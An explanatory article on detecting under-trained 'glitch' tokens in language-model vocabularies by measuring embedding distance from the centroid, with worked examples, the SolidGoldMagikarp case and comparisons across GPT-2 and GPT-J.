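# Finding anomalous tokens by their distance from the embedding centroid

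## What are token embeddings, and why are some tokens a problem?

Analysts use distance from the embedding centroid to find items in a language model's vocabulary that the model never learned to handle. A language model splits text into tokens and stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Analysts average all the embeddings to get the centroid, rank the tokens by their distance from it, and look at both ends of the ranking. This requires only the embeddings, so anyone who can download a model can do it without access to the training text. Since early 2023, analysts have used this method to find strings that look out of place in a vocabulary, such as usernames and scraps of program code, and some of them make a model behave strangely.

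### How text becomes tokens

A language model receives text as numbers, which a separate program called the tokenizer produces. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a symbol or a single byte. In many vocabularies it can also include the space before a word, so "gold" and " gold" are different tokens. The ten models that Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined in *GlitchPatch* have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens.

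Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a method for compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours, turns the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. The paper's toy text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" are adjacent nine times, and no pair is more frequent, so the first merge creates "es". The second merges "es" and "t" into "est". A few steps later, "l" and "o", which are adjacent seven times, become "lo", and then "lo" and "w" become "low". The developer chooses the number of merges, and the finished vocabulary holds the starting characters plus one new token for every merge.

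To tokenize new text, the program applies the same merges in order of priority. Common words usually become one token and rare words several. The model receives each token as a single number, with no direct information about the token's letters.

BPE never removes a token from its vocabulary. In the toy text, a "t" follows every "es", so "es" is no longer used after the second merge, but it stays in the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues mention a real case in a footnote, where every "safeguar" in their training text had merged into "safeguard", so the token "safeguar" never appeared in the tokenized text. Such unused tokens can arise even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text.

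The text used to train a tokenizer often differs from the text used to train the model. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a study of problem tokens across many open models, explains that the tokenizer usually learns from a smaller dataset, which ideally represents the model's training data but may not. Many developers reuse an existing tokenizer instead of training their own. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) criticises this habit because the inherited vocabulary often suits other data or other languages. A string becomes a token because it is frequent in the tokenizer's training text. If the string is missing from the model's training text, the model has no examples of how the token is used.

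A model can have more problem tokens when its tokenizer was built from different text than the model was trained on. The developers of GPT-NeoX 20B, an open model, built its tokenizer from the Pile, the same collection of text on which they trained the model. Land and Bartolo tested the 993 tokens that looked most suspicious and confirmed that the model could hardly reproduce 10 of them. OLMo v1.7 7B, also an open model, uses the same tokenizer but was trained on a different collection, and they confirmed 178 of 993 tokens there. An increase is what one would expect, but the models differ in other ways too, so the different training text may not explain all of it.

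### Embeddings and logits

A token's number has no meaning of its own, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 are not necessarily similar. The model uses the number to look up a row in a table called the input embedding matrix, which has one row per token and *d* columns. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, *d* is 768. The row is the token's input embedding, which enters the first layer of the network. The entries start as arbitrary small values, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

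At the other end, the model has to predict the next token. Its layers have by then turned the text so far into another vector of *d* numbers, the final hidden state, here written *h*. The model compares *h* with a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, again one per token. (Researchers also call the matrix that holds them the unembedding matrix.) If *u*ᵢ is the output embedding of token *i*, then the token's score, its logit, is the dot product of the two vectors:

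logitᵢ = *h* · *u*ᵢ = *h*₁*u*ᵢ₁ + *h*₂*u*ᵢ₂ + … + *h*_d *u*ᵢ_d

Some models add a separate constant to each token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose *d* is 2, the hidden state is (2, 1), and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "tea" with output embedding (1, 1) and "tax" with (−1, 0). The logit of "tea" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and that of "tax" is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −2. Softmax gives "tea" a probability of about 99.3 per cent. An output embedding that points roughly the same way as the hidden state gets a high logit, and an embedding that points away from it gets a negative logit. A token can therefore be very unlikely if its output embedding points in the opposite direction to the hidden states that usually occur.

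The two matrices have the same shape, and a model can use one matrix for both jobs. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended this design, known as tied embeddings, after finding that it improved several models' predictions. Tying the embeddings also saves memory. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate that the two separate matrices of Pythia 70M, a very small research model, make up more than 73 per cent of its parameters. The share falls to about 9 per cent in the 2.8-billion-parameter version, so tying saves a smaller share of memory in large models.

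GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix for both. Among later models, smaller ones tend to tie them and larger ones tend to keep them separate. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties them in models with up to 4 billion parameters and keeps them separate in models with 8 billion or more. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the tied models, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 among the untied ones.

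Whether a model ties its input and output embeddings affects how distances between them should be measured. An untied model has two matrices, each with its own centroid, and a token can have an ordinary position in one and a strange position in the other. A tied model uses a single matrix for both input and output, and that matrix is more like an untied model's output matrix than its input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues showed this by comparing tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, after fitting the best linear map from one set of vectors to the other. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The tied embeddings had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output embeddings, but only 0.525 to its input embeddings. The two versions were trained on different editions of the training data, but the same pattern appeared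 when the researchers compared GPT-Neo with Pythia.

### The case of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 models share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), which was once someone's username. In early 2023, two researchers who had noticed the string while examining embeddings asked GPT-3 models to repeat it, and the models answered "distribute" instead.

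This error was systematic. The investigators ran one of the models, davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 for following instructions, at a setting that always selects the most probable next token. ChatGPT gave the same answer over many attempts. It also repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". Other tokens led to evasions, insults, or the letters of an unrelated word. By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT had stopped making these errors, but the older GPT-3 models still made them.

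The investigators then tested every token in the vocabulary with similar requests and found 374 that the models failed to repeat. They judged 241 of these to be merely confused. For instance, ChatGPT turned "ignty" into "sovereignty", a reasonable guess for a fragment that hardly ever stands alone. The remaining 133 or so were truly strange. So even in the original case, there was no sharp line between working and faulty tokens.

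The likely explanation is that the username was common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare or absent in the text used to train the model. The model therefore had an embedding for the token but few or no examples from which to learn what it meant or when to produce it.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is no longer a problem, but later vocabularies have other problem tokens. Land and Bartolo found " ForCanBeConverted" in models from the Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3 families. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues reported failures in much newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Their main example is "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library. The model described the icon library when the name was written with a space, as "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when it was the single token "fortawesome". Errors like this can cause harm in ordinary software, where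 such strings appear as product names, database fields and identifiers in code. Tang and colleagues tested a sample of failing tokens in more realistic tasks on five of the models, which copied text containing the tokens correctly only 39.5 per cent of the time.

Estimates of how common problem tokens are depend heavily on the test. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a vocabulary as problem tokens, while Tang and colleagues report between 12 and 20 per cent. The difference is mostly due to method. Land and Bartolo checked only the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, and counted a failure when the model gave the token a probability below 1 per cent in prompts that called for repeating it. Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary. They asked the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and counted a mistake on any of these tasks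 as a failure. A model can easily miscount the letters of a familiar word, and between 15 and 29 per cent of their failing tokens failed only the counting task.

### Position, training and behaviour

Writers on the subject often use one name for several things. Land and Bartolo describe glitch tokens as vocabulary items that are nearly or entirely absent from training, while Tang and colleagues define them by the wrong outputs they cause. It pays to keep three terms apart:

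- An outlier is a token whose embedding lies unusually far from the centroid, or unusually near to it. This is a fact about geometry, and a short calculation settles it.
- An under-trained token is one that occurred rarely in the model's training text; a token that never occurred there is untrained. Settling this takes a count of the training text, which few developers publish.
- A glitch token is one that makes the model misbehave, for example by failing to repeat it. Only prompting the model can show this.

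The centroid method measures how far a token's embedding is from the centroid. An unusual distance suggests that the token had little training, which in turn suggests that the model will handle it badly. Both inferences are reasonable, but either can be wrong.

Factors other than rarity can also move a token's embedding. For OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues plotted each embedding's norm (its distance from the origin) against the token's frequency. In the output matrix and the tied matrix, norms grew with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then shrank for the most common tokens. A very common token and a much rarer one can therefore have the same norm, so distance alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

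The second step can fail because a model may handle a token correctly even if it was rare in its training data. Land and Bartolo selected suspicious tokens using measures related to centroid distance, but in most models prompting confirmed only 5 to 50 per cent of those they tested. Some of the rest were probably not under-trained, and others were rare tokens that the model could still reproduce. The outcome also depends on the model. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that use the GPT-2 vocabulary, but not in either of the GPT-2 models they tested. They prompted each model only with the 2 per cent of tokens ranked most suspicious, so GPT-2 may still be unable to repeat the string. Tang and colleagues tested whole vocabularies and found 22,026 failing tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 15,878 in the 70B version, which has the same 128,256 tokens.

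Bad behaviour also doesn't prove that a token was poorly trained. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 online post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. The post reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave very strange replies to the words "see the below" followed by a dash. These are everyday English words, and there is no reason to think any of the tokens was rare in training. According to the post, the model treated the message as an unfinished text and continued it.

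## How is distance from the centroid calculated and read?

Calculating the distance takes only an average, a subtraction for each token, and Pythagoras' theorem. It is harder to decide which matrix to measure, which rows to leave out, and what to compare an unusual distance with.

### The procedure

The analyst first chooses a matrix. If the embeddings are untied, it makes sense to run the calculation on both the input and output matrices, because a token's input embedding depends mostly on how often the token appeared in the model's input during training, and its output embedding on how often the model had to predict it. Land and Bartolo mention control tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, which appear constantly in the input but are never prediction targets. Such a token can look well trained in the input matrix and untrained in the output matrix.

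The next step is to drop the padding rows. Developers often round up the size of the matrix to suit their hardware, which leaves rows that belong to no token. GPT-J has 50,400 rows for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 143 rows are padding. Rumbelow and Watkins left these rows out of their GPT-J rankings in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. The padding makes up less than 0.3 per cent of the matrix, so it would hardly move the centroid, but it could fill one end of the list with entries that no text can produce.

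Which other rows to exclude depends on the purpose. *LLaCO* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, measured the angles between embeddings in existing models. It excluded special tokens and any row with a norm of 10⁻¹² or less, which is effectively zero. A study of angles has to exclude near-zero rows because a zero vector has no direction. Someone looking for problem tokens should keep such a row if it belongs to a real token, since an embedding that has shrunk to almost zero may well be untrained.

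The centroid *m* is the average of the *N* remaining rows, taken column by column:

*m* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_N) / *N*

The distance of an embedding *e* from *m* is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

|*e* − *m*| = √[(*e*₁ − *m*₁)² + (*e*₂ − *m*₂)² + … + (*e*_d − *m*_d)²]

In this second formula the subscripts number the columns of a single embedding. The whole procedure looks like this:

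```
E = input or output embedding matrix   # one row per token
E = rows of E that belong to a real token
convert E to 32-bit or 64-bit numbers
m = average of the rows of E
for each token i:
    dist[i] = square root of sum((E[i] - m)^2)
sort the tokens by dist
print the first 100 and the last 100
```

For GPT-J this means processing about 206 million numbers, which an ordinary laptop can do. The conversion in the third line matters because many models store their embeddings as 16-bit numbers. Rumbelow and Watkins list 21 GPT-J tokens at the average distance from the centroid, all with exactly the same value, 1.0029296875. The true distances almost certainly differ a little, but 16-bit numbers just above 1 come in steps of 1/1024. Ties in the middle of the list don't matter, but rounding can change the order at the ends.

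Rumbelow and Watkins published the hundred tokens nearest the centroid and the hundred farthest from it for three models. They also listed tokens at about the average distance, which are useful for comparison. In GPT-2 small, these included " Coast", " appetite" and " duck", all ordinary words. Analysts check both ends of the ranking because the anomalous tokens were near the centroid in some models and far from it in others.

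### A vocabulary of five tokens

A toy example in two dimensions shows how an untrained token can be the farthest from the centroid. Suppose training has placed four tokens at (4, 1), (2, 1), (4, −1) and (2, −1), and a fifth token, which never appeared in training, is at (0, 0). The centroid of all five is (2.4, 0). Two of the trained tokens are 1.08 from it and the other two are 1.89 from it, while the untrained token is 2.4 away.

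Now suppose the trained tokens are instead at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The centroid is then (0, 0), and the untrained token, whose embedding hasn't changed, is the nearest to it, at a distance of 0.

An untrained token can also lie away from the origin. If the first four tokens stay where they were and the untrained one is at (3, 0), the centroid is also (3, 0), and the untrained token is again the nearest. Its norm is 3, however, while the trained tokens have norms of 2.24 or 4.12, so sorting the five tokens by norm would put the untrained one in the middle.

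One token moves the centroid much further in this example than it would in a real vocabulary. The untrained token at (0, 0) is a fifth of the example's vocabulary, and it moves the centroid from (3, 0) to (2.4, 0). In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, even 1,000 tokens at a single point would move the centroid only 2 per cent of the way towards them.

### Distance and norm

A simple identity connects the norm (distance from the origin) with distance from the centroid. Any embedding *e* equals *m* + (*e* − *m*), so its squared norm is

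|*e*|² = |*m*|² + 2*m* · (*e* − *m*) + |*e* − *m*|²

Now average both sides over the vocabulary. The average of *e* is *m*, so the average of *e* − *m* is zero and the middle term disappears:

average of |*e*|² = |*m*|² + average of |*e* − *m*|²

In the first toy arrangement, the average squared norm (8.8) equals the squared norm of the centroid (5.76) plus the average squared distance from the centroid (3.04). *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) uses the matrix form of this identity for embeddings of whole sentences, and adding up the diagonal entries of the matrices gives the version above.

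GPT-J's embeddings illustrate the identity. According to Watkins's post *Mapping the semantic void*, their norms average about 2, their distances from the centroid average about 1, and the centroid is 1.718 from the origin. The squares of 1.718 and 1.003 (the more exact average distance) add up to 3.96, whose square root is 1.99, close to the average norm. Strictly, the identity uses the average of the squares, not the square of the average, but the values are so tightly bunched that the difference is small.

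The centroid of GPT-J's embeddings is far from the origin, so being near the centroid is quite different from having a small norm. The nearest tokens are about 0.06 from the centroid. Their norms must be between 1.65 and 1.79, and the smallest norm that Watkins reports for the whole vocabulary is 1.74. Their norms are therefore only a little over a tenth below average, although these tokens are about sixteen times closer to the centroid than a typical token. A token at the origin would be 1.718 from the centroid, farther than any actual token.

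One commenter on the post was surprised that the centroid was so far from the origin, since the average of many random vectors should be short. A long centroid seems to be normal in trained models. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) divided the norm of the centroid by the average norm of the embeddings. The ratio was between 0.63 and 0.82 in small models trained with Adam, the usual training algorithm. For GPT-J the ratio is 0.86, though the comparison is rough because the paper's analysis assumes tied embeddings and GPT-J's are untied. When they trained the small models with a modified version of Adam, the ratio fell to between 0.01 and 0.03. At that ratio the centroid is practically at the origin, so sorting tokens by norm gives almost the same list as sorting them by distance from the centroid.

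Measuring from the centroid makes sense for output embeddings because subtracting the centroid *m* from all of them leaves the model's predictions unchanged (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*). For a given hidden state *h*, every logit falls by the same amount, *m* · *h*, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The earlier example with "tea" at (1, 1) and "tax" at (−1, 0) shows this. Their centroid is (0, 0.5), and subtracting it gives (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). With the hidden state (2, 1), the logits change from 3 and −2 to 2.5 and −2.5. The difference is still 5, so the probabilities stay the same. The norms change from 1.41 for "tea" and 1 for "tax" to 1.12 for both, so the original difference in norm had no effect on the predictions. Each token's distance from the centroid is 1.12 before and after the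 shift.

This argument doesn't apply to input embeddings. Shifting them would change the vectors the first layer receives, and might change the model's behaviour. The origin also matters for input embeddings, because weight decay can pull unused ones towards zero. For untied models, Land and Bartolo therefore use the norm of the input embedding as their main measure.

### Cosine distance

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it ignores length. For an embedding *e* and the centroid *m* it is

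1 − (*e* · *m*) / (|*e*| |*m*|)

Cosine distance runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Land and Bartolo measure it from the average embedding of tokens already known to be untrained, instead of from the centroid.

The law of cosines connects it with Euclidean distance. If θ is the angle between *e* and *m*, then

|*e* − *m*|² = |*e*|² + |*m*|² − 2|*e*| |*m*| cos θ

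If every token had the same norm, Euclidean and cosine distance would rank the vocabulary identically. GPT-J's norms are fairly similar, ranging from 1.74 to 2.24. A typical token has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to the centroid, while the nearest tokens have more than 0.999, so they would stand out by either measure. The rankings can differ much more in a model whose norms vary widely.

Cosine distance compares only the directions of vectors, so it discards any information in their lengths. The case for using direction alone rests on layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, so the layer's input keeps the vector's direction but not its length. Several commenters on *Mapping the semantic void* objected that the post ignored this step. Length still has some influence, because the layers add their results to the original embedding, and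 a long embedding outweighs these additions more than a short one does. On the output side, length directly affects the logit, which is the product of the two vectors' norms and the cosine of the angle between them.

Cosine distance is also unreliable near the origin. In the first toy arrangement, the untrained token at (0, 0) has no direction, so its cosine distance is undefined. If rounding or another small disturbance moved it to (0.01, 0), its cosine distance from the centroid would be 0, the lowest possible value, but at (−0.01, 0) it would be 2, the highest. The Euclidean distances would be nearly the same, 2.39 and 2.41. In the second arrangement, the centroid is at the origin, so every token's cosine distance from it is undefined.

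Cosine similarity between two tokens has a related weakness when the centroid is far from the origin, because all the embeddings then share a large common part and point in roughly the same direction, whatever the tokens mean. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the same situation inside the layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2. The study averaged each token's vectors at every layer, and at GPT-2's last layer these averages were typically 0.3 times as far from their common centre as that centre was from the origin. The study therefore subtracts the centre before comparing directions. This remedy doesn't work when the centroid is the reference point, because subtracting the centroid from itself leaves zero.

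### How far is unusually far?

If the average distance is 1, a token at 1.31 is more remarkable in a space with more dimensions. The distances of randomly scattered points from their centre vary a lot in two or three dimensions, but are nearly all the same in thousands of dimensions.

Random Gaussian (bell-curve) vectors give a baseline. If the *d* coordinates of *e* − *m* are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, each squared coordinate has a mean of *s*² and a standard deviation of √2 *s*². Their sum, the squared distance, then has a mean of *ds*² and a standard deviation of √(2*d*) *s*². Taking the square root gives distances that cluster near *s*√*d*, with a standard deviation of about *s*/√2, or 0.7*s*. As *d* increases, the typical distance grows but the spread stays about the same.

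GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions, so for an average distance of 1, *s* must be 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. The standard deviation of the distances is then about 0.011. The largest of 50,257 Gaussian values is usually a little over 4 standard deviations above the average, so the farthest token should be at about 1.05 and the nearest at about 0.95.

The table compares this baseline with the distances Rumbelow and Watkins measured. The expected range assumes independent Gaussian coordinates with the same average distance as the real embeddings.

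| Model | Dimensions | Average distance | Expected range | Measured range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 3.39 | 3.02 to 3.76 | 1.53 to 5.57 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1.84 | 1.70 to 1.98 | 1.10 to 3.34 |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.06 to 1.31 |

All three models have tokens far outside the expected range at both ends. The table also shows why raw distances can't be compared between models. A token 1.5 from the centroid would be much farther out than any token in GPT-J, well within the normal range for GPT-2 XL's more central tokens, and closer in than any token in GPT-2 small.

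A narrow histogram of distances from the centroid is unremarkable, and the tokens worth examining are those that fall outside the narrow band. Watkins found that GPT-J's embeddings lie in a thin shell around the origin and also in a thin shell around the centroid, and he at first mistook the overlap of the two shells for a special structure that needed explaining. Commenters pointed out that any Gaussian cloud in many dimensions looks like this, and one of them got the same two shells from a 1,000-dimensional cloud centred away from the origin. The distances from any other fixed point would be tightly bunched too, which Watkins accepted in a note he added to the post.

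Distances between pairs of tokens bunch together in the same way. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with 10,000 distances between random Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, most were around 25 and none was below 20. They explain that a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, and is called a "hub".

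GPT-J's near outliers should be extreme hubs. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, so two typical tokens, each at distance 1 from the centroid, are about 1.41 (√2) apart. A token 0.06 from the centroid is only about 1.00 from each of them. Rumbelow and Watkins came across the anomalous tokens through this effect. They had sorted the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, and the same odd strings kept appearing among the tokens closest to the centres of unrelated clusters.

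### Why the ranking has no natural cut-off

A token outside the Gaussian range is not necessarily a problem token, because real embeddings are not Gaussian. Their coordinates are not independent and differ in spread, and a cloud stretched in some directions behaves as if it had fewer dimensions. If GPT-J's embeddings varied as though they had only 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of the distances would be about 0.07, and a token at 1.3 would not be unusual. Having fewer effective dimensions makes it much harder to explain the tokens nearest the centroid. Even with 100 dimensions, the nearest token should be at about 0.7, but it is at 0.06.

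Token embeddings are stretched, and they also form many small clumps. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) compared the input embeddings of six open models with random Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and the same amount of stretching. Hu linked tokens whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold, chosen so that real and random tokens had the same average number of links. The largest connected group held 17 to 55 per cent of the random tokens, but only 2 to 13 per cent of the real ones. The clumps arise partly because a vocabulary contains several versions of the same word. Between 26 and 42 per cent of the links joined tokens that differed only in capital letters or surrounding spaces, but the clumps remained when Hu merged these versions. A group of related tokens may therefore share an unusual distance from the centroid just because their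 embeddings are similar.

Nielsen and colleagues examined five open models and also found that ordinary Euclidean distances bunched together in only some of them, though they had expected this in all five. A limit that suits one model may therefore flag far too many tokens in another, or too few.

In GPT-J, far more tokens lie at unusual distances from the centroid than have been confirmed as faulty. Watkins counts about 1,000 tokens closer to the centroid than 0.9 and about 500 farther away than 1.1. The Gaussian baseline predicts none in either group, because both limits are about nine standard deviations from the average distance. Land and Bartolo ranked GPT-J's tokens by norm and tested the top 999, but confirmed only 200 as problem tokens. Even allowing for problem tokens they missed, it seems unlikely that all 1,500 outliers are faulty.

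Land and Bartolo acknowledge that their rankings give no "definitive selection threshold". Their 2 per cent limit is a compromise between finding more problem tokens and running more tests. They checked this limit on OLMo v1.7 by prompting the model with nearly the whole vocabulary, 49,575 tokens. This confirmed 191 problem tokens, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2 per cent. The limit therefore worked well, but for one model and with a measure other than distance from the centroid, and they had to test the model's behaviour to establish this.

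## Do problem tokens lie far from the centroid or close to it?

Problem tokens can lie close to the centroid or far from it. Rumbelow and Watkins ranked the same vocabulary by distance from the centroid in three models, and the anomalous tokens were closest in GPT-2 small and GPT-J but farthest in GPT-2 XL. They noticed the close tokens first because the experiment that led them to the method tends to produce tokens near the centroid.

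### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that they found the anomalous tokens by accident. In January 2023 they were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, building a tool that searches for the input most likely to make a model produce a chosen output. The search moves through the space of embeddings, so it works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings.

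To examine this, they sorted the vocabulary with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with a chosen number of centres at random positions, assigns each token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Many of the clusters held tokens with related meanings, and different random starts gave much the same clusters.

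To see what each cluster was about, they then looked up the token nearest to its centre, but the results made no sense. The same few strings kept coming up, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp", "cloneembedreportprint" and some control characters (invisible codes that once steered printers and terminals). These tokens seldom belonged to the clusters they came up for, and many of them were grouped together in a few clusters of their own.

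A token at the overall centroid can be closer to a cluster's centre than the cluster's own members typically are. Suppose every token in a cluster is at distance 1 from the overall centroid, and the cluster's centre is at distance 0.6. By the identity in the previous section, the average squared distance of the members from their own centre is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so a typical member is 0.8 from it, while a token at the overall centroid is only 0.6 from it. The same holds for any such cluster whose centre is less than about 0.71 from the overall centroid. The token still doesn't join the cluster, because k-means assigns each token to its nearest centre, and if the strange tokens form a clump, the clump's own centre is nearer.

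Rumbelow and Watkins correctly guessed that many of the problem tokens were among the closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. They had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest norms in the vocabulary. They were probably working with GPT-2 small at that point, since they describe the clusters as lying in 768 dimensions. In GPT-J, the first guess would have been nearly right, because the tokens closest to that model's centroid also have some of the smallest norms.

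At this stage they had a rule that worked but could not explain why. They suspected the tokens had played little part in training, but admitted they had no good argument for why this should put the tokens near the centroid.

### Hubness

Rumbelow and Watkins found the anomalous tokens near the centres of clusters, and also among the nearest neighbours, by cosine distance, of almost any individual token they tried. A commenter called justin_dan pointed out that this is hubness, the effect described in the previous section.

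To measure the effect, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, list the *k* nearest neighbours of every point in a data set and count how many lists each point appears in. The average count is always *k*, but the counts can be very uneven, and the points with very high counts are the hubs.

In a test on 10,000 random Gaussian points, each point's count was the number of other points that had it among their five nearest neighbours. In 3 dimensions, a point's count was almost uncorrelated with its distance from the mean of the data (a rank correlation of −0.05). In 20 dimensions the correlation was −0.88, so points closer to the mean usually had higher counts. The correlation was about the same in 100 dimensions, but the skewness of the counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution, kept rising, from 0.1 in 3 dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

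In thousands of dimensions, random points have no close neighbours, and each is nearer to the centre than to any other point, so a central point is among the nearest neighbours of every other point. This doesn't happen in 3 dimensions, because a point at the edge of the cloud has neighbours at the edge that are closer to it than a central point is. Radovanović and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian data. They compare a point at the expected distance from the centre with one that is two standard deviations closer. Beyond a certain number of dimensions, the gap between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data keeps widening as dimensions are added.

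Hubness explains why tokens near the centroid are among the nearest neighbours of many other tokens, but not how they came to be near it. Random points in many dimensions rarely fall near the centre, and Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs can count as outliers for this reason. Something in how the models were built or trained must have put the anomalous tokens there.

Token embeddings also differ from a single Gaussian cloud because they form clusters. In most of the 50 real data sets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, a point's count depended more on its distance from the nearest cluster centre than on its distance from the overall average. We would therefore expect each cluster in a vocabulary to have different hubs. The same tokens can appear beside the centres of many unrelated clusters only if they are exceptionally close to the overall centroid. The GPT-J tokens that do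 so lie at about 6 per cent of the average distance from it.

### The three rankings

The table gives the nearest, average and farthest distances in each model, with example tokens from the lists that Rumbelow and Watkins published. Quotation marks show where a token begins with a space.

| Model | Nearest to the centroid | About average | Farthest from the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.53: " externalToEVA", "quickShip", " TheNitrome" | 3.39: " Coast", " appetite", " duck" | 5.57: "SPONSORED"; then "soDeliveryDate" (5.41), "theless" (5.18) |
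| GPT-2 XL | 1.10: "'re"; then " It" (1.11), " That" (1.13) | 1.84: " jumper", " runway", " phosphate" | 3.34: "rawdownload"; then " RandomRedditor" (3.33), " TheNitrome" (3.32) |
| GPT-J | 0.062: " attRot"; then " SolidGoldMagikarp" (0.063), " TheNitrome" (0.064) | 1.003: " Paul", " Russian", " Net" | 1.309: a space and part of a character; then "gif" (1.23), "kids" (1.20), "journal" (1.19) |

The token " TheNitrome" is the simplest example of the reversal. Its distance from the centroid is 45 per cent of the average in GPT-2 small, 6 per cent in GPT-J, and 181 per cent in GPT-2 XL. All three models use the same vocabulary, so the difference can't come from the tokenizer.

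In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest the centroid are among the most common in English. All 21 on the published list are everyday words, endings such as "'re" and "'m", or punctuation. Searching near the centroid, which finds problem tokens in GPT-J, would instead find the tokens that appeared most often in GPT-2 XL's training data.

If Rumbelow and Watkins had clustered only GPT-2 XL's tokens, the strange strings would probably not have appeared next to the centres of unrelated clusters. If the direction from the centroid to an anomalous token is roughly at right angles to the direction to an ordinary one, the two tokens are about 3.80 apart (the square root of 1.84² + 3.33²), while two ordinary tokens are only about 2.60 apart. By Euclidean distance, the anomalous tokens should be what Radovanović and colleagues call antihubs, points that are close to hardly any others.

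#### Tokens that cannot occur in text

Some tokens in this vocabulary are certain to be untrained, so we can check the reversal without judging which strings look strange. The vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, but 13 of those bytes never appear in UTF-8, the standard text encoding, so properly encoded text can't produce their tokens.

The published lists show all 13 tokens as the same replacement symbol, but their index numbers identify them. All 13 are among the 50 tokens nearest to the centroid in GPT-J. Six are among the 21 nearest in GPT-2 small, and two are among the 20 farthest in GPT-2 XL. So some tokens that the models can never have seen in training are close to the centroid in one model and far from it in another.

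Several entries at the far end of GPT-J's ranking are also printed with the replacement symbol. Five of these are single bytes that UTF-8 does use. They begin the codes of characters such as phonetic symbols and Armenian letters, so they could have appeared in the model's training data.

#### A flat stretch at one end

Within each model, the anomalous tokens are also almost the same distance from the centroid. The 21 nearest tokens in GPT-2 small all lie between 1.5305 and 1.5370. The 20 farthest in GPT-2 XL lie between 3.32 and 3.34, and the 28 nearest in GPT-J between 0.062 and 0.064. Distances at the opposite ends vary much more. GPT-2 small's 20 farthest tokens, for example, range from 4.99 to 5.57.

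In GPT-J, this means that the tokens are practically in the same place. Two tokens within 0.065 of the centroid can be at most 0.13 apart, while ordinary tokens are about 1.41 apart. Equal distances don't guarantee this in the other two models, where the tokens could in principle lie in quite different directions from the centroid. They probably share a position in GPT-2 small too, because if they were scattered independently around its centroid at an average distance of 1.53, their distances would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 by the Gaussian estimate. That is six times the entire range of distances in the published list. A shared position would also fit the observation that the tokens formed clusters of their own.

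### Suspicious tokens at both ends

GPT-2 small is harder to classify because problem tokens also appear among those farthest from its centroid. Four of the 20 farthest tokens, "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "isSpecialOrderable" and "natureconservancy", are on the list of about 140 candidates that Rumbelow and Watkins compiled for their odd behaviour in GPT-3 models. The first three look like field names from a web shop's code.

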